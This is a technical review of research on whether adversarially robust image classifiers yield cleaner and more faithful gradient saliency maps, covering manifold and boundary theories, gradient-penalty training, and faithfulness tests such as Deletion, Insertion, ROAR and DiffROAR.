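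With L∞ distance, the same reasoning gives |⟨*x*, *g*⟩|/‖*g*‖₁, which is largest when the gradient is nonzero only at the pixel with the largest value. So a classifier gains L2 robustness from a gradient that looks like the image and L∞ robustness from a sparse one. The gradient can come to resemble the image without becoming sparser.

With a bias term *b*, the distance can differ from α by up to |*b*|/‖*g*‖. Networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) behave similarly. Without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles every class score, and each score equals ⟨*x*, *g*⟩ exactly. Biases add a remainder that stays constant near any given image. Etmann and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound, made up of the alignment and error terms, on a network's estimated distance to the boundary. The bound is informative only when the error terms are small.

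To test the link, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a series of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying robustness with a gradient penalty instead of adversarial attacks. Median alignment rose with median distance to the boundary on both datasets, but on MNIST it levelled off at a distance of about 2.4. At about the same point, the part that depends on ⟨*x*, *g*⟩ suddenly made up much less of the score, and the constant remainder made up more.

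Etmann and colleagues' account also implies that, within a single network, images further from the boundary should have gradients that resemble them more. They found that distance and alignment were correlated on MNIST but not on ImageNet. The median of ⟨*x*, *g*⟩/‖*g*‖ on ImageNet was close to zero, so images lined up with the gradient about as often as against it. The rise in median alignment therefore reflects a wider spread of values in both directions. The measure also depends on how the pixels encode the image. On MNIST, black pixels have the value zero and add nothing to ⟨*x*, *g*⟩, even where the network responds to the absence of a stroke. For photographs, then, the evidence that distance from the boundary makes a map look like its image is weak.

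### Directions in which images vary

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares the gradient with the ways images can vary. Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images occupy a much smaller set, which the paper treats as a smooth surface, or manifold, of far fewer dimensions. A small change along the manifold gives another plausible image, while a change off it adds something no photograph would contain.

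They split the gradient into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They prove that, for very small noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the off-manifold share of the noise's effect on the output. So a network ignores such off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies on the manifold. For CIFAR-10, they estimated that the manifold has 128 dimensions, compared with 3,072 pixel values per image, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off the manifold.

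Srinivas and colleagues argue that adversarial training should reduce the network's sensitivity off the data manifold before its sensitivity along the manifold. The adversarial objective does not distinguish between the two kinds of direction, so they attribute the difference to the training data. Reducing sensitivity along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart and raises the ordinary loss. Reducing it off the manifold does not raise that loss, because no training images lie there. They present this as a hypothesis with supporting arguments and admit that they have no rigorous proof.

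A gradient on the manifold could still highlight the background, so they consider an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class. If the background is unrelated to the label, it affects the probability of the image equally under every class, so it cancels out of the classifier's gradient, leaving only the parts that distinguish the classes. In practice, many backgrounds correlate with the label, and then even the ideal gradient may not single out the object.

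This account implies that resemblance should peak at a moderate level of robustness, because once the off-manifold part of the gradient is gone, a network can become more robust only by ignoring real differences between images. Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, trained with L2 attacks, random noise or gradient penalties. They compared each gradient with the direction that would make the image more probable according to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and scored the similarity using a measure that tracks human judgement. With all three methods, similarity rose and then fell. Sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant at first, then dropped along with accuracy.

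They found the same decline in very robust networks trained on small ImageNet pictures. It also fits the skin-lesion maps of Margeloiu and colleagues, which were clearest at moderate L2 budgets and noisy at large ones. Sparsity, however, kept rising with the L∞ budget in Lunk and colleagues' networks. A network trained at a large budget might therefore have a very sparse map that looks less like the picture.

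Another experiment placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distraction. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the robust network much more so. The letter was unrelated to the label, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a distraction does predict the label.

The manifold account explains more of the evidence on how saliency maps look than the L1 argument does. It also applies to L2 training and randomized smoothing, which can produce recognizable gradients even though neither gives a reason to expect sparse ones. Its weakness is that both the manifold and the ideal gradient are measured using estimates from other neural networks.

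### Gradients and nearby decision boundaries

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain the cleaner maps by the shape of the decision boundary. "Normal" in the title refers to the normal vector, which is perpendicular to a surface. They argue that the normal of the boundary nearest to an image gives the right explanation of its classification, because it shows the direction in which the smallest change would alter that classification. In a linear classifier, the gradient points in this direction. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, and the gradient at an image describes only the piece containing that image. The nearest boundary may lie in another piece, and its normal may point in a different direction from the gradient.

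If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, and the nearest boundary is *r* away, then the gradient at the image differs from the boundary's normal by at most λ*r*. Robust networks tend to have a smaller λ, which tightens this limit, but they also have a larger *r*, which loosens it. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found an average *r* of 0.55 for a standard ResNet-50 and 2.62 for one trained at an L2 budget of 3, so λ would have to fall almost fivefold to keep the limit the same.

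On 1,500 ImageNet images, the difference between the two vectors was 8.48 for the standard network, 0.41 for the L2 network, and 2.25 and 1.61 for networks trained at L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Some of this drop may only reflect shorter gradients, because the difference would also fall if both vectors shrank without changing direction. The search for a boundary also failed on about a quarter of the images for the standard and L2 networks.

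Unlike the other accounts, this one implies that a standard network could yield cleaner maps without retraining if the gradient were taken at the boundary instead of at the image. Wang and colleagues tried two methods. One takes the plain gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find. The other, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, averages gradients along the line from that example to the image. The table shows the share of each map's total positive score that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

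| Attribution method | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 (L2, ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

On the standard network, the gradient at the nearest boundary did no better than the plain gradient. This is a problem for the theory, which predicts that the boundary gradient should give the clean explanation that the plain gradient doesn't. Wang and colleagues reply that a single boundary captures too little and that an explanation needs to combine several nearby ones. Their method for combining them improved on ordinary Integrated Gradients, but on the standard network SmoothGrad did just as well without searching for a boundary. Even the plain gradient of the robust network put more of its score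 on the object than any method did on the standard network. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from changes that adversarial training makes to the network, and better use of nearby boundaries recovers only part of it.

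## Can penalizing input gradients give robustness and interpretability together?

Adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on the size of the input gradient, so one alternative that takes less compute is to skip the attacks and penalize the gradient directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried this in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, before Tsipras and colleagues described the gradients of robust networks. They suspected that noisy saliency maps and vulnerability to attack have the same cause. If the gradient is large at background pixels, an attacker can exploit those pixels, and a method such as SmoothGrad may hide the problem by smoothing them out of the map. A network with small, smooth gradients should then be easier to interpret and harder to fool.

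### Double backpropagation

The method adds the squared length of the input gradient to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each batch of images, the training algorithm first backpropagates from the loss to the pixels to get the gradient. It sums the squares of the gradient's entries, multiplies the sum by λ, and adds the result to the loss. It then backpropagates again, including through the first backward pass, to find how each weight affects this total. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this technique, called double backpropagation, in 1992 to help networks generalize. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in standard training, while adversarial training took about three times as long.

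They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on letters in various typefaces (notMNIST). They compared a gradient penalty with standard training, adversarial training using a one-step attack at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened output probabilities of an earlier network. Against one-step attacks computed on a different network, the gradient-penalized networks were generally the most accurate at budgets above 0.3, while adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at smaller budgets. The penalized networks were still vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients, and the resulting images fooled all the other networks too.

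To test interpretability, Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people digits that an attack had altered until a network classified each one as a chosen wrong digit, the target. The participants named the two labels they found most plausible.

| Participants' answers | Gradient-penalized network | Standard network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target chosen first | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
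| MNIST: mistake "reasonable" | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| House numbers: target chosen first | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| House numbers: mistake "reasonable" | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

The results weakly favour the gradient penalty. The differences from the standard network in the "reasonable" rates had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant found the image unrecognizable. The study included no adversarially trained network, and it measured how convincing the altered images were, not whether anyone understood the network better.

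Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the saliency maps only by eye, and found the penalized networks' maps smoother and more intuitive than the adversarially trained network's. But they trained that network against a one-step attack with a large budget, so it poorly represents later networks trained against multi-step attacks.

### When a small gradient hides a nearby error

The penalty controls the gradient only at the training images, and a network can have a tiny gradient there and still change its prediction a short distance away. For example, if a classifier has a single input *x* and the score *wx*, the gradient of its logistic loss at an example with *x* = 1 and the label +1 has size *w*/(1 + *e*^*w*). This is 0.27 for *w* = 1 and about 0.00000004 for *w* = 20. Both classifiers change their prediction at *x* = 0, so they are equally easy to fool. The second has a smaller gradient because it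 is more confident, which flattens its loss around the example.

An attack that follows the gradient may fail on such a network even though the network is not robust. This is called gradient masking, and it happened to the distilled networks in Ross and Doshi-Velez's comparison. Many of those networks' gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the attack left the images unchanged. Adversarial examples made for other networks fooled the distilled networks at least as often as they fooled undefended ones.

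The gradient-penalized networks did not show this pattern, since attacks using their own gradients worked better than attacks using gradients from other networks. But one-step attacks can greatly overstate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack at 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

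Stronger attacks broke many defences that had relied on gradient masking, and AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) became the standard test, according to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). AutoAttack combines four attacks. One of them uses no gradients, so masking is unlikely to inflate the scores, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

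Jacobian regularization, a related penalty that shrinks the gradients of all the class scores, gave only modest protection against multi-step attacks. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255, the regularized network had 11.23% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for an adversarially trained network with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

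### Training the explanation directly

Noack and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the link between robustness and interpretability also runs in the other direction, so that a network trained to have interpretable gradients becomes robust. Their loss adds two terms to the ordinary one:

$$L(x,y)\;-\;\lambda_d\cos\big(J(x),I(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda_m\|J(x)\|$$

Here *J*(*x*) is the gradient of the correct class's score and *I*(*x*) is a target saliency map. The first added term turns the gradient towards the target, and the second keeps it small. The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with values close to the average set to zero. Training with these targets raised accuracy under the same CIFAR-10 attack to 18.78%, and accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same as with Jacobian regularization.

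The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. Jacobian regularization produced smaller gradients but less robustness. On MNIST, accuracy under attack also fell as Noack and colleagues shuffled more of the pixels in the target maps.

It is less clear whether the targets helped because they were interpretable. In another set of CIFAR-10 networks, those trained with target maps from a robust network reached 14.25% accuracy at 8/255. Those trained with maps from a standard network, smoothed and cleaned in the same way, reached 1.84%, no better than the 1.87% from completely shuffled maps. The useful information may have come from the robust network rather than from the clarity of its maps. But Noack and colleagues point out that the robust network's SmoothGrad maps usually worked better as targets than its plain gradients, which suggests that the new networks did more than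 copy the robust one. They do not recommend the method as a defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network first.

Ganz and colleagues removed that dependence. Their loss uses cosine similarity to compare the gradient of every class score with a target direction, and it doesn't penalize the gradient's size. The simplest targets don't involve a neural network. The target for the class "horse", for example, is the average horse picture minus the current image.

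Their best targets came from a diffusion model, which estimates the direction that would make a noisy image more probable. They computed this direction once for images of the class and once for images in general. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the second from the first gives the direction that makes the class more probable. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, L2 budget 0.5 | AutoAttack, L∞ budget 8/255 |
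|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned with diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

This is stronger evidence for the reverse link, because the class averages contain no information from a robust network and masked gradients are unlikely to make a network look robust under AutoAttack. Stronger alignment also made the networks more robust. But Ganz and colleagues judged the alignment by eye, from images that an attack had changed heavily towards another class.

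Their method beat adversarial training in settings where the latter did badly. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, it kept 43.53% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. It also did better under L2 attacks on a vision transformer trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached only 5.50% accuracy under L∞ attacks. Training ran 2.13 times as fast as seven-step adversarial training, not counting the several hours needed to train the diffusion model.

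A network can also be trained to keep its explanations the same under attack, whatever they look like. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) does this with class activation maps, coarse heatmaps whose entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor. Suppose the true class scores 5 and a wrong class scores 1. A successful attack must bring the wrong score at least level with the true one, so the changes in the two scores must total at least 4. Ignoring the constant factor, the entries of the two maps must then also change by at least 4 in total. If training keeps the total change below 4, the attack cannot succeed.

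Penalizing changes in the true class's map alone gave little robustness in Boopathy and colleagues' experiments, with 6.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 200-step PGD attack at 8/255. Penalizing changes in the other classes' maps as well gave 27.0% or 29.0%, depending on how they searched for the perturbation, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training. They also checked for two signs of gradient masking and found neither. Larger perturbation budgets made attacks more successful, and one-step attacks did not beat multi-step ones.

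However, 17.0% is a weak baseline. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy at the same budget, though under a 20-step attack. Boopathy and colleagues also tested only 200 images. On MNIST at the training budget of 0.3, adversarial training did better, with 89.0% against 79.0% and 84.5%. The method also saves little computation in principle, since training must still search for a damaging perturbation of every image.

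The maps did become more stable, although a stable map can still be wrong. When Boopathy and colleagues attacked the maps themselves on Restricted ImageNet at 8/255, the rank correlation between the original and altered maps was 0.673 for standard training, 0.884 for adversarial training and 0.946 for the first version of their method.

### Penalizing the sensitivity of internal activations

Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, suggest that robust networks are more interpretable mainly because they resist random noise, and less because they resist worst-case perturbations. To compute their penalty, which doesn't require double backpropagation, they make five noisy copies of each training image at a fixed L2 distance and measure how much each neuron's activation changes. They average the change over the neurons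 in each layer, divide it by the distance, and sum the results over all layers.

They tested the penalty on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and scored Integrated Gradients maps over the whole test set. The faithfulness score reflects whether the prediction changes when the pixels that the map rates as important are removed. Local sensitivity measures how fast the map changes under small changes to the image, so lower is better.

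| Network and training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Faithfulness | Local sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10, standard | 97% | 0% | −0.22 | 52.95 | 0.59 |
| PreResNet10, activation penalty | 90% | 49% | 0.46 | 10.32 | 0.68 |
| PreResNet10, Jacobian regularization | 90% | 47% | 0.15 | 20.21 | 0.65 |
| PreResNet10, adversarial | 79% | 58% | 0.42 | 19.89 | 0.64 |
| VGG19, standard | 96.2% | 2% | −0.176 | 43.52 | 0.638 |
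| VGG19, activation penalty | 93.1% | 13% | −0.076 | 14.96 | 0.744 |
| VGG19, Jacobian regularization | 92.9% | 15% | −0.133 | 21.89 | 0.665 |
| VGG19, adversarial | 94.1% | 42% | −0.222 | 16.65 | 0.694 |

The activation penalty gave the best explanations on most of these measures, although adversarial training gave more robustness. Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust networks have more faithful explanations than standard ones. The PreResNet10 results support this, but the VGG19 results do not. Among the VGG19 networks, the adversarially trained one was by far the most robust but had the lowest faithfulness score, below even the standard network's. All four scores were negative.

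### Gradient penalties at ImageNet scale

For years, gradient penalties seemed much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used a gradient penalty that nearly matched adversarial training. They penalized the L1 norm of the loss gradient, which corresponds to L∞ attacks, and trained only on unaltered ImageNet photographs. They started with a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, that had already received standard training.

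| Training of Swin Transformer | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, L∞ budget 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial, three-step | 77.20% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

The gradient penalty gave 92% of the robustness of adversarial training in 63% of the computing time. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain this robustness. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew, and doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%. A 100-step PGD attack using the network's own gradients reduced accuracy to 54%, while adversarial examples generated on the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 63.59%. If the gradients had been masked, the transferred examples would probably have reduced accuracy more than the direct attack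 did.

Even so, the concern about small gradients at the data point was partly right. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradient at points between each image and its adversarial version. The two robust networks had similar gradients at the image itself, but a short distance away the gradient-penalized network's gradients were larger. The accuracy gap between the networks also widened as the budget increased, though it stayed below 10 percentage points.

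Earlier penalties may have failed because of the activation function. With ReLU activations, a gradient-penalized ResNet-50 reached 16.94% accuracy on unaltered images and 6.82% under AutoAttack. With GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, it reached 60.34% and 30.00%, close to the 59.34% and 32.64% from adversarial training. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a score is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the borders. A ReLU readout is a small ReLU network that computes a score from another network's activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives that penalizing the gradient of this score gives no training signal to the readout's biases or to the network before it. The penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues uses the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the predicted probabilities, so this can explain only part of the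 failure.

More recent methods are designed to avoid differentiating twice or to control the gradient over a wider area. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a penalty that takes no derivative with respect to the input and matches 40-step adversarial training, but only on MNIST. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) indirectly reduces curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. On Imagenette, this made saliency maps about as resistant to attack as an explicit curvature penalty did, with roughly a quarter of the training computation. This result is about the stability of the maps, not the classifier's accuracy.

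The gradient-penalized Swin Transformer also had cleaner saliency maps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the saliency at each pixel with the logarithm of the image's edge strength there. The correlation was −0.45 for the standard network and +0.56 for both the gradient-penalized and the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained network's gradients were sparser, but almost all of the difference was in the green colour channel, and the researchers could not explain why.

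They then trained a network to align its class-score gradients with image edges, without penalizing their size. The network kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. When they instead aligned the saliency map, which uses the absolute value of the gradient, the map matched the edges but the network did not become robust. The gradient had the right size at each pixel, but its sign, which the map does not show, flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next.

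## Are the cleaner saliency maps also more faithful?

Researchers usually test a saliency map's faithfulness by removing pixels and measuring the effect, because there is no correct explanation to compare the map against. On several of these tests, plain gradient maps from adversarially trained networks score better than those from standard networks. But two of the most widely used tests are misleading for this comparison because adversarially trained networks are less confident in their predictions.

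### Deletion and Insertion

To compute the Deletion score, the researcher blanks out an image's pixels, starting with those the saliency map scores highest, and plots the network's probability for the class. The score is the area under this curve. If the highest-scoring pixels matter to the prediction, the probability falls early and the area is small, so lower scores are better. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher scores are better.

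Suppose a standard network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a robust network gives it 0.6. Suppose also that both networks have the same saliency map, and that removing or restoring pixels changes their probabilities by the same proportion. The columns show the share of pixels removed (Deletion) or restored (Insertion).

| Test and network | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
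| Deletion, standard | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Deletion, robust | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Insertion, standard | 0 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.563 |
| Insertion, robust | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.375 |

The two saliency maps are identical, but the robust network gets the better Deletion score and the standard network gets the better Insertion score. Dividing each curve by the network's probability for the full image would remove both differences in this example.

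Real networks differ in confidence by about this much. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found an average confidence of 0.89 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for a robust one. They ran nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks. Ten were standard and robust versions of five architectures, and the other two were ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images (AdvProp). For each standard and robust pair, they used 2,000 images that both networks classified correctly.

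The robust networks scored better on Deletion with every group of attribution methods, and the standard networks scored better on Insertion. For a photograph of a pay phone, the standard and robust GoogLeNets produced similar-looking heatmaps, yet the robust network's heatmap scored better on Deletion and the standard network's scored better on Insertion. Across networks, average confidence and average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. The AdvProp networks fit this pattern, since their confidence and Deletion scores were both similar to those of the standard ResNet-50. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs.

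### Which attribution methods improved

Nourelahi and colleagues also used two localization tests, which do not depend on confidence. The Pointing Game counts a map as correct if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. The second, stricter test derives a box from the map and counts it as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover.

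On these tests, robust networks did significantly better with the three gradient-based methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of the other pixels). There was no significant difference for Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, or the four methods that perturb the image and measure the effect on the output. Those four include LIME, which hides random groups of neighbouring pixels, and RISE, which averages random masks, weighting each by the score its masked image gets.

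Adversarial training helped most where the maps were noisiest to begin with. On average across the ten standard and robust networks, Grad-CAM passed the stricter localization test on 62.29% of images and plain gradients on 47.03%. Someone who only wants a map that marks the object can use Grad-CAM on a standard network and avoid losing accuracy to adversarial training.

Localization tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because a network may actually use the background. We therefore cannot tell from the localization results alone whether the robust networks' gradient maps are better explanations or whether those networks rely more on objects.

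### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion can mislead even within a single network, because partly blanked images are unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid this. The researcher makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels, a fixed share of each image, with a constant value, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the maps found the informative pixels, the new network's test accuracy should be low. A companion test, keep-and-retrain (KAR), replaces the lowest-scoring pixels instead, so good maps should leave accuracy high.

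*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) examines whether the gradients of robust networks are better explanations or only look better. It applies both tests to small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The paper points out that some earlier methods produce sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the input image, which reveals little about the network's decision.

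They explain the better-looking gradients with an early version of the manifold argument that Srinivas and colleagues later developed. For each of three datasets, they trained a generative network to compress and rebuild images, and used the distance between an image and its rebuilt version to estimate how far the image lies from the manifold of natural images. Adversarial examples made on robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those made on standard networks, and training against larger perturbations brought them closer still.

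Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training straightens a tilted decision boundary. Imagine two classes as long, thin, horizontal clouds of points laid end to end. Because the clouds are thin, a steeply tilted line can separate them, but the shortest way across that line leads out of the clouds into empty space. If the line is upright, the shortest way across it leads from one cloud to the other. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so removing the tilt turns the gradient towards real differences between the classes. In a two-dimensional experiment, adversarial training removed the tilt, and a larger perturbation budget removed more of it. But this is weak support for the conjecture. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) points out that Ilyas and colleagues had shown theoretically that the picture does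 not carry over to more than two dimensions.

To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained three new networks for each share. They scored each map by how much better it did than a random ordering of the pixels. Scores rose with the training budget on both ROAR and KAR, except on KAR for the plain gradients of networks trained with L2 attacks.

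Networks trained with L2 attacks did slightly better on ROAR, and those trained with L∞ attacks did much better on KAR. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that L2 training is better at highlighting important pixels and L∞ training at identifying unimportant ones. This fits how the gradients looked, which was smooth after L2 training and sparse but broken up after L∞ training. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave higher scores than the gradient alone.

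Apart from the same exception, faithfulness scores fell almost steadily as accuracy on unaltered images rose. Kim and colleagues varied only the attacks used in training, and larger attack budgets both raise the scores and lower accuracy, so some such relationship was bound to appear. The result doesn't show that every way of improving gradients must make a network less accurate.

Retraining has its own drawback. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels help a new network predict the label, but the network that produced the map may have used other pixels. The test also fails when information is redundant. For instance, if every pixel in an image reveals the label, accuracy stays high whichever pixels the researcher removes.

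### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues tested a more specific assumption behind gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more than pixels with smaller ones. They keep only the *k*% of pixels with the largest gradients in every image, train a new network on the result and record its test accuracy. They then do the same with the *k*% of pixels with the smallest gradients, and subtract:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{largest }k\%}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{smallest }k\%}$$

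If the new networks reach 60% and 45%, DiffROAR is 15 percentage points. A random ordering gives zero on average, and a negative value means the pixels the map ranks lowest are more informative than those it ranks highest.

For standard networks, the result depended on the dataset. The score was positive for fully connected networks on house numbers (SVHN) and close to random on Fashion-MNIST. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, it was negative whenever *k* was below about 40%. In those cases, picking pixels at random would have been a better way to find the most informative ones than following the gradient.

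Robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger budgets raised their scores, under both the L2 and L∞ norms. Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with three other architectures. At *k* = 20%, standard training gave scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 6/255 gave about 15. The pattern held when the learning rate and other retraining settings were changed, and when the gradient of the loss replaced the gradient of the class score.

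Retraining affected the results. When Shah and colleagues tested the original networks directly on the masked images, the ResNets showed the same contrast, but the standard and robust fully connected networks both had positive scores. They attributed this inconsistency to the masked images being unfamiliar to networks that weren't trained on them.

DiffROAR scores may also depend on the pattern of blanked pixels, not just the values of the remaining ones. If a map traces the outline of a shirt, the blanked pixels form the shape of a shirt, which a new network can learn to recognize. Robust networks' maps follow outlines more closely, so this could affect their scores more than those of standard networks.

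### A dataset where the informative pixels are known

To avoid depending on a retrained network, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image consists of two squares, one above the other. One square holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. A map that shows what the network used should therefore highlight only the digit.

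The gradients of the standard networks highlighted both squares, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues found the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits. Five other methods, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, also marked the uninformative square on standard networks but not on robust ones. One of the five, occlusion, does not use gradients.

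Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. They tested this by always putting the digit at the top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit, even though the lower square looked the same as before. They also ruled out leftover randomness from the start of training as the cause, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

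They then proved that leakage occurs in a simplified case. Suppose an image has ten entries. One of the first five, chosen at random, holds the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine hold zero. For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at each of the first five entries and zero at the last five. The gradient separates entries that can be informative from those that never are, but it doesn't show which one is informative in a given image. Networks they trained in the standard way behaved as the theorem describes, while a network adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 0.35 had a large gradient only at the entry holding the label.

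A short calculation shows why adversarial training can have this effect. Suppose the first entry holds +1 and the next four are empty. A network that adds up these five entries gets a score of 1, but an attacker can lower each entry by 0.35, making the score 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and flipping the answer. A network that ignores any entry of size 0.35 or less is safe, because the first entry is still 0.65 after the attack. On the unaltered image, small changes to the four empty entries don't affect this second network's output, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. Shah and colleagues leave open how far this happens in deep networks trained on photographs.

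It is debatable whether leakage makes a gradient map unfaithful. Drawing part of a digit in the uninformative square would change a standard network's score, and the gradient correctly measures that. But the map misleads because people usually read it as showing which parts of the given image the network relied on. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage is natural in hindsight but consider it a serious problem for this use. On this view, adversarial training makes the gradient a better guide to what the network relied on.

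### Sensitivity to an attribution method's settings

Most attribution methods have settings that the user must choose, such as the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad. Bansal and colleagues measured how much a map changes when only one of these settings changes. If two reasonable settings give clearly different maps of the same prediction, at least one of the maps is probably misleading.

SmoothGrad maps of robust networks hardly changed as the number of noisy copies rose from 50 to 800. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps was more than five times as large for a standard ResNet-50 as for the robust one. Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small blurred region that removes the network's confidence, was also more stable on robust networks. Its maps were 1.4 times as consistent when the number of search steps changed, and 1.22 times when the random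 seed changed.

Robust networks did not consistently improve LIME or maps made by sliding a grey patch over the image. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training protects a network against small changes to individual pixels, while these methods hide whole regions. That would also explain why robust networks did not improve perturbation methods in Nourelahi and colleagues' localization tests.

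The choice of settings also affects published scores. Bansal and colleagues scored each map on Deletion, Insertion and localization while varying the settings, and the scores varied 2.4 times as much on standard networks as on robust ones. For localization, the standard deviation of an image's score was typically 0.51 times the mean on standard networks and 0.31 times the mean on robust ones. A comparison of two attribution methods on a standard network can therefore depend heavily on their settings.

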